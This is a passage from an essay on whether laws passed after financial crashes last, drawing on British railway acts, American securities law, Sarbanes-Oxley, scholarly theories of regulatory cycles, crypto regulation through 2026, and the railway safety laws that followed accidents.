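In Britain, the Railway Companies Act 1867 required auditors to certify a dividend before a company could pay it, which made it harder to pay shareholders out of money raised from other investors. It also stopped creditors from seizing locomotives and carriages, so that a bankrupt line could keep running. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1868* made every railway company publish half-yearly accounts in a standard form, with an estimate of its capital spending for the next six months. Shareholders and lenders could have a copy on request. Anyone who knowingly signed a false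 statement risked prison. Holders of two fifths of the ordinary shares, or half of the debt, could ask the government to send inspectors. Auditors no longer had to own shares in the company they audited.

The accounting rules in the 1868 Act were a direct response to the hidden borrowing of the 1860s. Hail and colleagues count the Act among the single-industry rules that shaped accounting more widely. The rules lasted 94 years, until the UK Parliament repealed them in 1962, when the railways had been state-owned for fourteen years and had no shareholders to protect. But Odlyzko calls the 1860s boom the last of Britain's great railway manias, so the rules never faced another one.

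### The American securities acts

Congress took longer to pass the laws of the 1930s than Sarbanes-Oxley. Senate hearings ran for more than a year, and Ferdinand Pecora, the committee's lawyer, used them to show that manipulation and fraud by financial firms had caused the crash. In the meantime, voters replaced the president and much of Congress. The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies that sell shares to the public to register the sale and disclose their finances. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended regulation to the exchanges and to companies whose shares already trade on them, and it created the SEC.

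Both acts are still in force, although Congress and the SEC have amended them many times and added exemptions. They survived the electronics boom of the 1960s and the internet boom, and by that measure they are the most successful laws in this section. They are weaker evidence about technology crashes, because radio shares were only a small part of what Congress was responding to.

Sarbanes-Oxley also remains law. Besides the limits on auditors' consulting, it requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's accounts, bans most company loans to executives, and requires independent directors on the committee that oversees the audit. It created a public board to supervise auditors. It also requires managers to assess the internal controls that keep their company's accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to test that assessment.

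Congress first loosened this last requirement in 2010, when it permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the outside auditor's test. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 extended the exemption to newly listed companies with less than $1 billion in yearly revenue, for up to five years. It also let such companies sound out large investors before filing their plans to sell shares, and relaxed the limits on research by the banks that handled the sale. Supporters wanted more young companies to list. Congress made these changes about a decade after the internet crash, while the Nasdaq index was still well below its 2000 peak. Parliament had likewise relaxed its rules for railways in 1858, before railway shares had recovered.

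The settlement on stock analysts comes closest to a rule that a technology crash produced on its own. During the internet boom, analysts at large investment banks recommended the shares of companies whose business the banks wanted. Twelve banks and two individuals settled the resulting cases, with court judgments in October 2003 and September 2004 (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). The settlement totaled $875 million, according to Roland's *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement* (2025). The banks also promised to separate their analysts from the bankers who sold services to companies, and a chaperone had to be present whenever the two groups spoke.

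The settlement allowed for these promises to end if general rules replaced them. A court relaxed some of the promises in 2010. In 2015 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, adopted an industry-wide rule on the same conflicts. The banks asked to be released from the remaining promises, the SEC agreed on 5 December 2025, and the court approved. In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, SEC commissioner Uyeda (2025) described the old requirements as outdated and costly.

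Levitt objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that analysts might become corrupt again without the chaperones. FINRA's chief executive, Cook, answered in *Time to Move On* that bankers still may not read draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and that analysts may not solicit banking business. The FINRA rule also covers more than 250 firms that the settlement never did. Cook was defending FINRA's own rules, but his best evidence is a case from 2014, when several banks competed to handle a share sale. Analysts from banks inside the settlement broke the rules on soliciting business despite the chaperones, as did analysts from banks outside it, and FINRA punished both groups. The rules separating analysts from bankers have thus survived in a weaker form that covers more firms, but the strictest part ended during the AI boom.

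### Whom the laws protect

| Law | What came before it | Whom it mainly protects | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 | Business failures | Shareholders and creditors | Replaced in 1856; audits became optional |
| Railway acts of 1867 and 1868 | Railway and banking crashes, 1866–67 | Shareholders and lenders; passengers in a few sections | Accounting sections repealed in 1962 |
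| Securities acts of 1933 and 1934 | Crash of 1929 and the Depression | Buyers of shares | In force, with more exemptions |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act 2002 | Internet crash, Enron, WorldCom | Shareholders | In force; small and newly listed firms exempt from part of it |
| Analyst settlement 2003 | Internet crash | Readers of banks' share research | Ended in 2025; a general rule remains |

The table supports the claim that crashes produce investor-protection law and hardly any safety rules, with one exception, the 1868 Act. Its "Provisions for Safety of Passengers" required a means of communication between passengers and crew on any train that ran more than twenty miles without stopping, with a fine of up to £10 for each failure. Another part let the government appoint an arbitrator to settle claims by people injured in accidents. But the Act was a general railway bill that began with accounting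 rules and also made railways provide smoking compartments and forbade special trains to prize fights. The demand for a way to call the guard owed more to a notorious murder on a London train in 1864 than to the crash.

Sarbanes-Oxley made it a crime to destroy or falsify records in order to obstruct a federal investigation. Congress was thinking of the shredding of Enron's audit papers, but the provision covers federal investigations of any kind, which would include those into safety. The laws that followed cryptocurrency crashes deal mainly with protecting customers' money.

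The evidence for the claim is biased because the list starts from well-known financial laws. Banner counted only securities rules, and Hail and colleagues counted only rules on accounts and investors, so neither could have found a safety rule that followed a crash. A fairer test would start from safety rules and work back to what prompted them.

There is still good reason to expect crashes to lead mainly to financial laws rather than safety laws. People who lose money complain about the sellers of shares, legislators call bankers and accountants to testify, and the proposals already available come from people who study companies and markets. When RCA's shares lost almost all their value, radio sets did not become more dangerous. The 1868 Act suggests that a crash could contribute to safety indirectly, because someone with a safety proposal can add it to a bill lawmakers are already writing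 about the industry.

### Hasty or misdirected laws

Critics argue that laws made after crashes are often bad, in which case little would be lost if they didn't last. Romano calls the corporate governance parts of Sarbanes-Oxley "quack" remedies. She argues that existing research gave Congress little reason to expect them to work. Audit committees with only independent directors had shown no clear advantage over those with an independent majority, and companies that bought consulting from their auditors did not have worse audits. Few members of Congress seemed interested in these questions. Senator Phil Gramm, who opposed much of the bill, said, "It's hard to argue logic in a feeding frenzy." Of the 53 senators who spoke in the July debate, 23 discussed longer prison terms, eight discussed audit committees and six discussed loans to executives.

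The costs fell hardest on small companies. In an early 2004 survey of finance executives, companies with more than $5 billion in revenue expected to pay an average of $2.9 million for outside help with the internal-control rules. Those with less than $25 million expected to pay $222,200, about fifteen times as much relative to revenue. Only ten small companies answered, so the ratio is rough, but it helps explain why Congress later exempted them.

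The legal scholar Paul Mahoney complains instead that established firms turn such laws to their own advantage. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's account of his work on the Securities Act of 1933, large investment banks lost business through the 1920s to newer rivals that sold shares directly to the public. The large banks sold through networks of dealers and wanted them all to start selling at the same time, so that none could take another's customers, but they couldn't enforce this. Mahoney found that their trade association had discussed the problem five years before the Act. The Act solved it by making it illegal to promote or sell new shares before an official date. The large banks regained their lost market share, and many of the newer firms disappeared.

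*Wasting a crisis* (Mahoney, 2015) makes a general version of this argument, that politicians avoid blame for a crash by saying that bad behaviour in the market caused it and that more regulation would have prevented it. Romano likewise cites research finding that manipulation and fraud weren't widespread before 1929, and blames the Depression on mistakes in monetary policy, which the securities acts could not fix.

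A law can be worth having even if it doesn't cure the crisis that produced it. Investors in the next boom may benefit from honest accounts, whatever caused the last depression. Mahoney's evidence shows that the 1933 Act helped the big banks, but it could also have helped investors, and his book has a chapter called "What the Securities Act got right". *Criticizing the Critics* (Brown, 2006) concedes that Congress drafted Sarbanes-Oxley unevenly and skipped some of the usual scrutiny, but argues that the law appears to have improved corporate governance. Brown also admitted that nobody yet had conclusive figures on whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

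Romano's own account weakens the charge of haste, because it shows that the main ideas were old. Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s, and the SEC had spent two years on it before Enron failed. In 2002 the opposition was weaker. Romano considers the loss of the usual bargaining a defect, since business and the accountants would normally have pointed out a bill's flaws. But the same bargaining had blocked Levitt in 2000. If regulated firms have as much influence over the details as Mahoney believes, a slow debate in good times gives them more opportunity to use it.

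Romano and Mahoney both recommend a sunset clause, which makes a law expire or come up for review after some years, when lawmakers have had time to learn how it works. The University of Virginia quotes Mahoney as wanting one in any regulation written right after a crisis. The difficulty is the one Banner identified, that a few years after a crash, prices may be rising again and too many people may be making money for the law to have defenders. The analyst settlement partly avoided this problem by having the banks' promises end when replacement rules arrived, not on a set date.

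## Whether the laws survive the next boom

Parliament loosened its checks on British railways before the boom of the 1860s, and Congress exempted small and newly listed companies from part of Sarbanes-Oxley within ten years of passing it. But the securities acts of the 1930s have outlasted every American boom since. Scholars disagree about which outcome is normal.

### New institutions, a ratchet or a cycle

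The economist Carlota Perez gives the most hopeful account, in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s, among them railways, mass production and computing, and divides each into two halves. During "installation", financiers rush money into the new industry until prices no longer reflect profits and crash. During "deployment", the technology spreads through the economy over two or three decades. At the turning point between the two, governments build the institutions the new economy needs, and power shifts from financiers to the firms that make things. Perez doesn't think this happens automatically, because governments can fail to act.

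The new institutions Perez describes need not be stricter. In 1855, a few years after the railway crash, Parliament let ordinary companies limit shareholders' losses to what they had put in. That fits her account, though the change helped promoters. It is hard to say what would count against her theory, because a turning point has no fixed length. Perez later treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of a single turning point. The British railway crash of 1866 falls within what she dates as a deployment period.

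Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, argues for the ratchet theory, in which Congress answers every financial crisis with a law that adds to regulation, and these laws then pile up. In the United States, a committee, a chamber of Congress or the president can block a repeal just as they can block a new law. Firms that have already paid to comply also lose interest in repeal, because the cost of compliance keeps smaller rivals out. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, described regulation as "a bit of a moat around our business". Romano acknowledges that laws passed in quiet times sometimes loosen the rules a little.

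The legal scholar John Coffee agrees with her about the first few years but disagrees about the rest. He argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that regulators put a crisis law into effect half-heartedly and then enforce it weakly, and that the legislature finally cuts it back, a pattern he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He explains it using the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Banks lobby all the time, while investors pay attention only when they have just lost money.

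Coffee's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American response to the financial crisis of 2008. Regulators drafted rules on bankers' bonuses but never adopted them. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Still, in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) thought the surviving rules were clearly better than those in force before the crisis.

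Romano fears that the mistakes in hasty laws will stay on the books, while Coffee thinks the industry quickly gets those mistakes removed, and then much of what was useful as well.

### Counting banking laws

Romano tested the ratchet on 25 statutes that Congress passed between 1927 and 2010, taken from the U.S. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's list of the most important banking laws. She classes ten of them as crisis-driven, meaning that Congress passed them during one of three crises or within two years of its end. The crises are the Great Depression of 1929 to 1933, the savings and loan crisis of 1984 to 1991, when more than 2,000 lenders failed, and the global financial crisis of 2007 to 2010.

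Her first check is a runs test, which uses the order of events in a series, such as heads and tails in a row of coin tosses, to test whether they bunch together more than expected by chance. The crisis-driven statutes bunch together far more than that, with a test statistic of −4.06. The other fifteen, with a statistic of 0.65, show no pattern. But much of this result follows from the definition. A statute counts as crisis-driven only if it falls in one of three short periods, so these statutes could hardly have been spread evenly over the century.

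The second check avoids the problem by putting all the statutes together. It estimates the chance that Congress passed an important banking law in year $t$:

$$\Pr(\text{statute}_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 C_t)}}$$

Here $C_t$ is 1 during a crisis and for two years afterwards, and 0 otherwise. Romano estimates $\beta_1$ at 1.35, with a standard error of 0.54. That corresponds to a new law in 10 of the 21 crisis years (48 percent) and in 12 of the other 63 (19 percent). This is good evidence that crises bring laws forward, though the estimate rests on only three independent crises.

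Crisis-driven statutes also contain more binding words, such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited". Romano counted an average of 1,220 in these statutes and 339 in the others. In the federal banking regulations, which agencies write to carry out the statutes, the count rose from 363 at the start of the Depression to 29,288 at the start of the global financial crisis. It dipped in the late 1990s, after Congress had passed several laws that loosened banking rules, but passed its old peak within three years of the low point.

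| Crisis | Statutes | Yearly growth in binding words | Months of recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | 2 | 12.0% | 43 |
| Savings and loan crisis | 6 | 2.4% | 8 |
| Global financial crisis | 2 | 10.8% | 18 |

The savings and loan crisis produced the most statutes and by far the least new regulation. One possible explanation is that failures were concentrated in the Southwest and Northeast and the stock market didn't crash. But more lenders failed than in the global financial crisis, and rescuing them cost the government more. Romano also considers politics. A Republican president faced a Democratic Congress for most of the crisis, while Democrats controlled both the presidency and Congress when the Depression statutes and the Dodd-Frank Act passed. She finds none of these explanations fully satisfactory.

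Two features of the results limit what they show about crises. Binding words grew by 10.25 percent a year between 1961 and 1976, when there was no crisis and Congress passed only one of the 25 statutes, so agencies can add a great deal of regulation without a crisis or much new legislation. The count also measures how much law there is, not how strictly regulators enforce it, so it would not fall if a regulator stopped bringing cases. Romano acknowledges this, and replies that bank regulators often impose new requirements through enforcement, which her count would miss as well.

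### The Bubble Act and Dagher's ten booms

In *Regulatory Cycles*, the economist Jihad Dagher (2018) reviews ten famous booms and crashes, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the American, Irish and Spanish crises of the 2000s. He counts enforcement as part of regulation, and finds that in nearly all ten cases governments loosened the rules or relaxed supervision as prices rose and tightened them after the crash, usually once voters had thrown out the party in power. During Japan's property boom of the 1980s, for example, the finance ministry dissolved the division that regulated financial institutions, and its remaining supervisors could examine a bank only once every two or three years.

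Sweden's banking crisis of the early 1990s fits the cycle least well. Sweden deregulated before its boom, but Dagher finds little sign that the government encouraged risky lending, that supervision got worse or that private interests wrote the reforms. He wonders whether strong public institutions can dampen the cycle. One case can't establish that, but it suggests that the cycle is a tendency of some political systems and isn't inevitable.

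The Bubble Act, the oldest and most quoted example, barred people from forming joint-stock companies, whose owners hold shares they can sell, without official approval. Parliament passed it in June 1720, when shares in the South Sea Company stood near £550, up from £120 in January. The steep fall began only in August, so Coffee is wrong to present the Act as an infuriated Parliament's response to the crash, and other writers often get the story wrong too. The company had pushed for the Act because hundreds of new ventures were competing with it for investors' money. The plan backfired when the government prosecuted three of those ventures and set off a panic that dragged down the South Sea Company's shares too.

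The crash did not produce the Bubble Act, but Dagher argues that it explains why Parliament kept the Act even though the company that wanted it was in disgrace and the law hampered new businesses for a century. Sir John Barnard's Act of 1734, which restricted bets on future share prices, is a better example of a law that came out of the crash.

The repeal of the Bubble Act fits the cycle. In the boom of the early 1820s, Londoners bought bonds from new Latin American states and shares in mining companies, and one promoter raised a loan for a country he had made up. Some members of Parliament wanted to enforce the Act more strictly, but others sat on the boards of the new companies, and Parliament repealed it in June 1825. Panic came late that year, and by the end of 1826 close to a tenth of English banks had failed. Historians disagree about how much the Act still mattered by then. The Act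 had survived an earlier technology boom, in canals in the 1790s, when promoters got their own Acts of Parliament, as railway promoters later did.

### When loosening comes first

Dagher started from famous crashes, so his method can't show how often governments loosen the rules and nothing goes wrong. Grimm, Schularick and Verner (2026) started from the rules instead. Their US Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Liberalizations, Booms, and Crashes*, covers 21 kinds of banking control in 18 rich countries from 1946 to 2020. It records 386 changes, of which 279 loosened a control and 107 tightened one.

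Nine of the controls directly limit how much banks can lend, such as caps on credit or barriers to opening a bank. When a country lifted one of these, lending to households and firms was about 3.5 percent higher after five years. Lifting three or more together raised it by over 12 percent. The economy grew faster for two to four years and then fell back to its old path. After eight years, the cumulative risk of a financial crisis was ten percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Loosening the other twelve kinds of control had no such effect.

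Britain loosened its financial rules and tightened them again in about two years. It abolished its controls on credit in September 1971, property prices soared, a group of smaller banks collapsed, and by the end of 1973 the authorities had reimposed limits on interest rates and introduced a new restraint on bank lending.

Coffee and Dagher mostly describe booms weakening laws, but deregulation can also come first and help cause the boom, as Parliament's 1858 change made the second railway boom easier to finance. A law that disappears before the next boom starts is even clearer evidence that caution didn't last than one that disappears during it. Grimm and colleagues estimate, however, that deregulation leaves people better off on balance unless they are unusually averse to risk.

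Their figures also seem to contradict Romano's. She finds that regulation grew for a century, while they find that governments lifted controls more than twice as often as they imposed them. Both can be right, because governments removed short, powerful rules, such as caps on lending, and wrote long ones about capital and risk. The amount of law therefore keeps growing, though its power to hold back a boom can still rise and fall.

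Almost none of this evidence comes from technology booms. Romano's three crises were banking crises, not the crash of 2000, and she leaves out Sarbanes-Oxley because it applies to all kinds of business. Most of Dagher's modern episodes were credit booms, and radio was only a small part of the one that ended in 1929. Perez's theory is about technological revolutions, but it rests on only five. Cryptocurrencies are useful to study because they have gone through several booms and crashes in little more than a decade, under governments that responded in different ways.

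### Japan after Mt. Gox

The Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox failed in February 2014, saying it had lost about 850,000 bitcoins, most of them its customers'. Japan's parliament responded in 2016 with a law that made exchanges register with the financial regulator and keep customers' money and tokens apart from their own. The law took effect in April 2017, as the next boom was accelerating. Parliament tightened it in 2019, after a large theft from another exchange.

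The law faced its hardest test when FTX failed in November 2022. FTX's Japanese subsidiary had kept its customers' assets separate, as the law required, and those customers could withdraw them from February 2023. Customers of the main exchange in the Bahamas, which had lent their deposits to a sister company, waited until 2025 for their first repayments. So a rule made after one crash lasted through two booms and limited the losses in a later crash. It is the clearest case of lasting caution in cryptocurrencies, and a good reason to doubt that the cycle is inevitable.

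The US Congress passed no law in response to Mt. Gox. New York State introduced a licence for cryptocurrency firms in 2015, which is still in force, but its regulator had begun work on the subject before the exchange failed.

### American enforcement after 2018 and 2022

The SEC relied on old law. The Securities Act of 1933, which requires registration and disclosure, covers any "investment contract" as well as shares. In the 1946 *Howey* case, about plots in an orange grove, the Supreme Court ruled that an investment contract exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. In July 2017, in the middle of a boom, the SEC warned that many new tokens fitted this definition.

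Most of the cases came after prices crashed. In 2019 the SEC fined Block.one $24 million, or 0.6 percent of the roughly $4 billion it had raised in an unregistered sale. It was tougher on the messaging company Telegram, which agreed in 2020 to return $1.2 billion to buyers. In December 2020, when bitcoin passed its 2017 peak, the SEC sued Ripple, whose token was one of the largest. Enforcement therefore continued into the third boom but did little to restrain it, partly because firms could move abroad. FTX's main exchange, for example, officially didn't serve Americans.

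After the 2022 crash, the SEC went after the biggest firms, suing the exchanges Binance and Coinbase in June 2023 for operating without registration. That November Binance pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case over money laundering and sanctions, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. A jury also convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Congress held hearings on FTX but did not pass a law on cryptocurrency exchanges. This counts against a theory that lawmakers always respond to a crisis, though Romano makes that claim only about banking crises.

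### The reversal of 2025

Bitcoin regained its old high in March 2024, and Donald Trump, who had once called it a scam, promoted it in his campaign that year. Industry-funded political committees spent about $130 million on the congressional elections, the kind of organised effort that Coffee's theory predicts. Within days of Trump's return to office in January 2025, the SEC withdrew guidance that had discouraged banks from holding customers' tokens. It dropped its case against Coinbase in February and the one against Binance in May. The Justice Department closed its cryptocurrency team in April, and in October Trump pardoned Binance's founder.

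The Securities Act stayed the same, but the SEC stopped suing people under it, so a count of binding words would have shown no change. The timing fits the boom-and-bust cycle, since prices were near a record. But the White House changed hands at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the reversal would have happened in a falling market. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes American crypto regulation as something that can change with each president.

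The SEC has since begun to put the new approach into writing. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has criticised his predecessors' "regulation by enforcement" (Reed Smith, *SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework*). In March 2026 the agency published its interpretation of how the *Howey* test applies to tokens (Greenberg Traurig, *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets*, 2026), and in August it proposed a set of exemptions. Under the two main ones, a start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years without registering its sale, and a larger project could raise up to $75 million a year (WilmerHale, *A Step Towards Clarity*, 2026).

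Under the same proposal, a project could certify that it had finished, or permanently given up, the work it promised to buyers, and its token would then no longer count as part of an investment contract. The proposal would also override state registration rules, though none of it was in force when the SEC published it, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026). The *Howey* test itself would remain, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. So the SEC is proposing to loosen the 1933 law as Congress has loosened Sarbanes-Oxley, by adding exemptions and leaving the main rule in place.

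### The stablecoin law

Congress did pass one major statute, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025, when bitcoin was close to a record. It covers stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of cash or safe, short-term assets for every dollar of tokens, publish their holdings monthly, and pay no interest to holders. Terra's failure in 2022 had shown the danger of doing without such reserves. Its stablecoin relied on traders swapping it for a sister token to keep its value, and when both collapsed, holders of the two tokens lost about $40 billion.

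The Act is stricter than what came before it, although Congress passed it in a boom and the industry lobbied for it. A government licence reassures customers, and the banks and payment companies that want to issue stablecoins could expect to meet the requirements. Romano's point that regulation can be a barrier to smaller rivals may explain part of the industry's support.

Coffee's first stage, slow implementation, has already appeared. Federal agencies had to finish their rules by 18 July 2026, according to Cahill's *Five Rulemakings in Ten Weeks* (2026). They missed the date, although they had proposed rules for most of the requirements, according to the state bank supervisors' *A Look Back at One Year of GENIUS Implementation*. The OCC, which regulates national banks, said it wanted a framework in which the industry can "flourish in a safe and sound manner". It must also decide what counts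 as interest, because a company could reward holders indirectly through a partner. Its draft presumes that some such arrangements break the ban on interest and leaves others to case-by-case decisions, according to Steptoe's *OCC Proposes GENIUS Act Implementing Rules*. That gives a later regulator plenty of room to be lenient. The delay is limited, though, because the Act takes effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest, according to Chapman's *GENIUS Act Rulemaking and Reporting Tracker* (2026).

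### Europe's rules for crypto-assets

The European Commission proposed the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in September 2020, before the crash of 2022. Bitcoin was trading at around $10,000, and much of the concern was about Facebook's plan to launch its own currency. Negotiators settled the text on 30 June 2022, seven weeks after Terra failed, and the European Parliament approved it in April 2023, five months after FTX collapsed. These failures probably made the law harder to oppose, but its main design was already in place.

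Under MiCA, an exchange needs a licence, valid throughout the EU, and must keep customers' assets separate from its own. Anyone offering a new token to the public must publish a document describing it. Issuers of stablecoins must hold reserves and redeem tokens at face value, and may not pay interest. The stablecoin rules have applied since June 2024 and the rest since December 2024. Existing firms had until 1 July 2026 at the latest to get a licence. The law took effect during a boom and was still in force when prices peaked in October 2025.

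Enforcement is the weak point in Europe as well. A firm can choose which country to apply in, so a lenient national regulator can let it into the whole market. In July 2025 the EU's markets authority criticised Malta's regulator for licensing a firm before settling some important questions. That December the Commission proposed that the markets authority supervise cryptocurrency firms directly.

| Measure | Crash before it | What became of it by December 2026 |
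|---|---|---|
| Japan's exchange law, 2016 | Mt. Gox | Lasted; parliament tightened it in 2019 |
| SEC cases over unregistered tokens and exchanges | 2018 and 2022 | Continued through the 2021 boom; SEC dropped the main cases in 2025, though the law is unchanged |
| SEC guidance on holding customers' tokens, 2022 | None; it came weeks before Terra failed | SEC withdrew it in January 2025 |
| MiCA, 2023 | Proposed before the 2022 crash | In force |
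| GENIUS Act, 2025 | 2022, at a distance | Still law; final rules late |

Few of these measures have been repealed outright. The only one to disappear was guidance, which the SEC could withdraw without a vote in Congress. Enforcement weakened first, and the measures that have lasted are statutes that impose specific duties, such as keeping customers' assets separate.

### Why Europe and the United States differ

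Coffee, writing about bank regulation in 2018, noticed that Europe had been slower than the United States to pass reforms after 2008 and much slower to undo them. When one party controls the American presidency and both chambers of Congress, lobbyists who win over its leaders have most of the support they need. No single party governs the EU, so lobbyists who win over the French or German government still have to lobby the other member states, the Commission and the Parliament.

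Cryptocurrency regulation fits this explanation, but the form of the rules seems to have mattered at least as much. Europe wrote its policy into a statute before the boom of 2024. The United States left its policy to an agency that could drop its own lawsuits and whose leadership changes with the president. Japan, where the same party has usually governed, has also kept its rules, which suggests that a specific statute can last without Europe's many vetoes.

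The obstacles in Congress now work against the industry. The Clarity Act, its main legislative goal, would divide oversight between the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would get most of the control. The House passed a version in 2025. Senate Democrats objected that it was too lenient, and on 15 September 2026 a motion to take it up failed 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes. The bill was still pending in mid-November, according to Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026), and the new Congress meets in January.

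Romano's argument about obstacles applies to loose rules as well as strict ones. A statute is hard to repeal whichever side passes it, while policies that depend on an agency's discretion can be reversed after the next election. In August 2026, Charltons Quantum reports, Atkins called legislation indispensable to keep the SEC's changes from "being unwound by a future rogue regulator". Unless Congress acts, a later chairman could again bring cases like those against Coinbase and Binance under the same 1933 law.

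## Why safety rules follow accidents more than crashes

The laws that follow market crashes mostly protect investors. The best way to judge whether crashes also make technologies safer to use is to start with safety rules and habits and look for what prompted them. Railways have the longest record, because Britain and the United States both counted railway deaths.

### Inspectors, bridges and brakes in Britain

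Britain's first railway safety law came five years before the peak of the 1840s boom. The preamble to the UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* gives "the Safety of the public" as its purpose. The Act required companies to give a month's notice before opening a line, and the Board of Trade, the ministry in charge, appointed an inspector to examine new construction. A smaller railway boom had ended in about 1837, so the Act followed a fall in share prices, but it came out of an 1839 parliamentary committee and dealt with how companies ran their lines.

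The official returns on The Peel Web, a history site, list 22 deaths in public accidents in the last five months of 1840 and 24 in all of 1841, a fall from about 4.4 a month to 2. This is weak evidence that the inspectors reduced deaths, because one or two bad collisions could account for most of the difference, and the counting began only with the Act.

Inspection did not prevent the best-known accident of the boom. On 24 May 1847 a new railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester, which a government inspector had approved the year before, collapsed under a local train, killing five people. Its designer, Robert Stephenson, had used girders of cast iron, which is strong under compression but snaps when it bends. He had added wrought-iron bars to take the strain, but he anchored them to the girders, so the bars moved with the girders and added almost no strength. When another inspector, Captain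 Simmons, drove a locomotive over the remaining girders, they sank by several inches.

The collapse caused a national furore, Taylor writes in *Iron, Engineering and Architectural History in Crisis*. By August the government had set up a Royal Commission on the use of iron in railways. The National Railway Museum notes that engineers propped up similar bridges, including one at York, and later replaced them with stronger designs. Railway shares had been falling for nearly two years by then, but the Commission was a response to the collapse.

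The Commission's report of 1849 condemned Stephenson's kind of girder, and that narrow lesson lasted through the boom of the 1860s. But engineers went on using plain cast-iron girders, which had the same weakness. At least four more railway bridges failed by 1891, mostly because of hidden flaws in the castings. A review recommended replacing such bridges generally only after the last of these failures, at Norwood Junction in London.

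Inspectors also spent decades urging railway companies to adopt three precautions: interlocking points and signals, so that a signalman couldn't set them in conflict; the block system, which keeps a train out of a section of track until the previous train has left it; and a continuous brake, which the driver could apply to every carriage at once. After a train crash in 1880, an inspector complained that the Board of Trade had been asking for better brakes for more than twenty years, while most of the main companies resisted and the Board had no power to compel them. The railway boom of the 1860s and the market crash that ended it both fell within those years, and neither changed the companies' minds.

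In 1871, Parliament gave railway inspectors formal powers to investigate accidents, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *175 years making Britain's railways safer*. This was five years after the financial crash of 1866, but only months after a run of fatal collisions in 1870.

The Armagh accident finally led to the rules the inspectors had wanted. On 12 June 1889 a train carrying about 940 people on a Sunday school outing stalled on a hill in the north of Ireland. The crew decided to take the front part ahead and come back for the rest. The train had a continuous brake, but of a type that stopped working when the carriages were uncoupled, so only a hand brake and some stones under the wheels held the ten rear vehicles. The front part rolled back slightly as it started and nudged them loose. They ran a mile and a half downhill, and eighty people died when they hit the next train, which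 had left the station after the usual interval of twenty minutes.

With an automatic brake, by contrast, air pressure or a vacuum holds the brake off, so any break in the connection applies it. In his report on the accident, transcribed on the family-history site Sinton Family Trees, Major-General Hutchinson concluded that such a brake would almost certainly have prevented it. He had told the same company so after a similar accident eleven years earlier. Only one engine and six vehicles in all of Ireland had automatic brakes.

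Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act 1889 within 79 days of a disaster that killed passengers. The Act, which is still partly in force, let the Board of Trade order every passenger line to adopt all three precautions and allowed companies to borrow to pay for them. The disaster was enough to get protections for passengers through Parliament, but ministers had dropped a provision to protect the men who coupled wagons together because it was too contentious.

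In *The Railway Magazine* in 1903, J. Holt Schooling compared the risk of dying in a train accident before and after the 1889 Act. His figures, reproduced in Farnworth's *Railway Statistics* (2024), show one passenger killed for every 17.9 million journeys between 1877 and 1881 and one for every 75.6 million between 1897 and 1901. This fourfold improvement overstates the effect of the Act, partly because the earlier figure probably includes the Tay Bridge collapse of 1879, which killed about 75 people. Without it, the earlier risk was around one in 33 million, and the improvement is a little over twofold. Some companies had also adopted the block system and better brakes before 1889. Still, government figures recorded in Hansard (1913) show that collisions involving passenger trains killed 12 passengers in 1875 and two in 1912.

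### American couplers and the panic of 1893

American railway workers faced much greater danger than British ones. To join two freight cars, a man stood between them as they came together and guided an iron link into a slot, then dropped in a pin. Many lost fingers or hands. In 1893, one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993).

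Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* describes a small group of regulators, workers and managers who campaigned through the 1880s for automatic couplers and for air brakes on freight trains. No single disaster led railways to adopt this equipment. Companies began installing it after 1888, partly because it made trains cheaper to run. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, published its first accident statistics in 1889 and 1890. Deaths that had attracted little notice one at a time in scattered freight yards were hard to ignore as a yearly total.

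Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act on 2 March 1893. It required automatic couplers and enough power brakes on interstate trains by the start of 1898, with a fine of $100 for each violation. It also stopped railroads from arguing that an injured man had accepted the risk by staying in his job. The panic of 1893 can't have caused the law. One large railroad had gone bankrupt ten days before it passed, but Congress had already argued over the bill for years, and the stock market didn't fall steeply until May.

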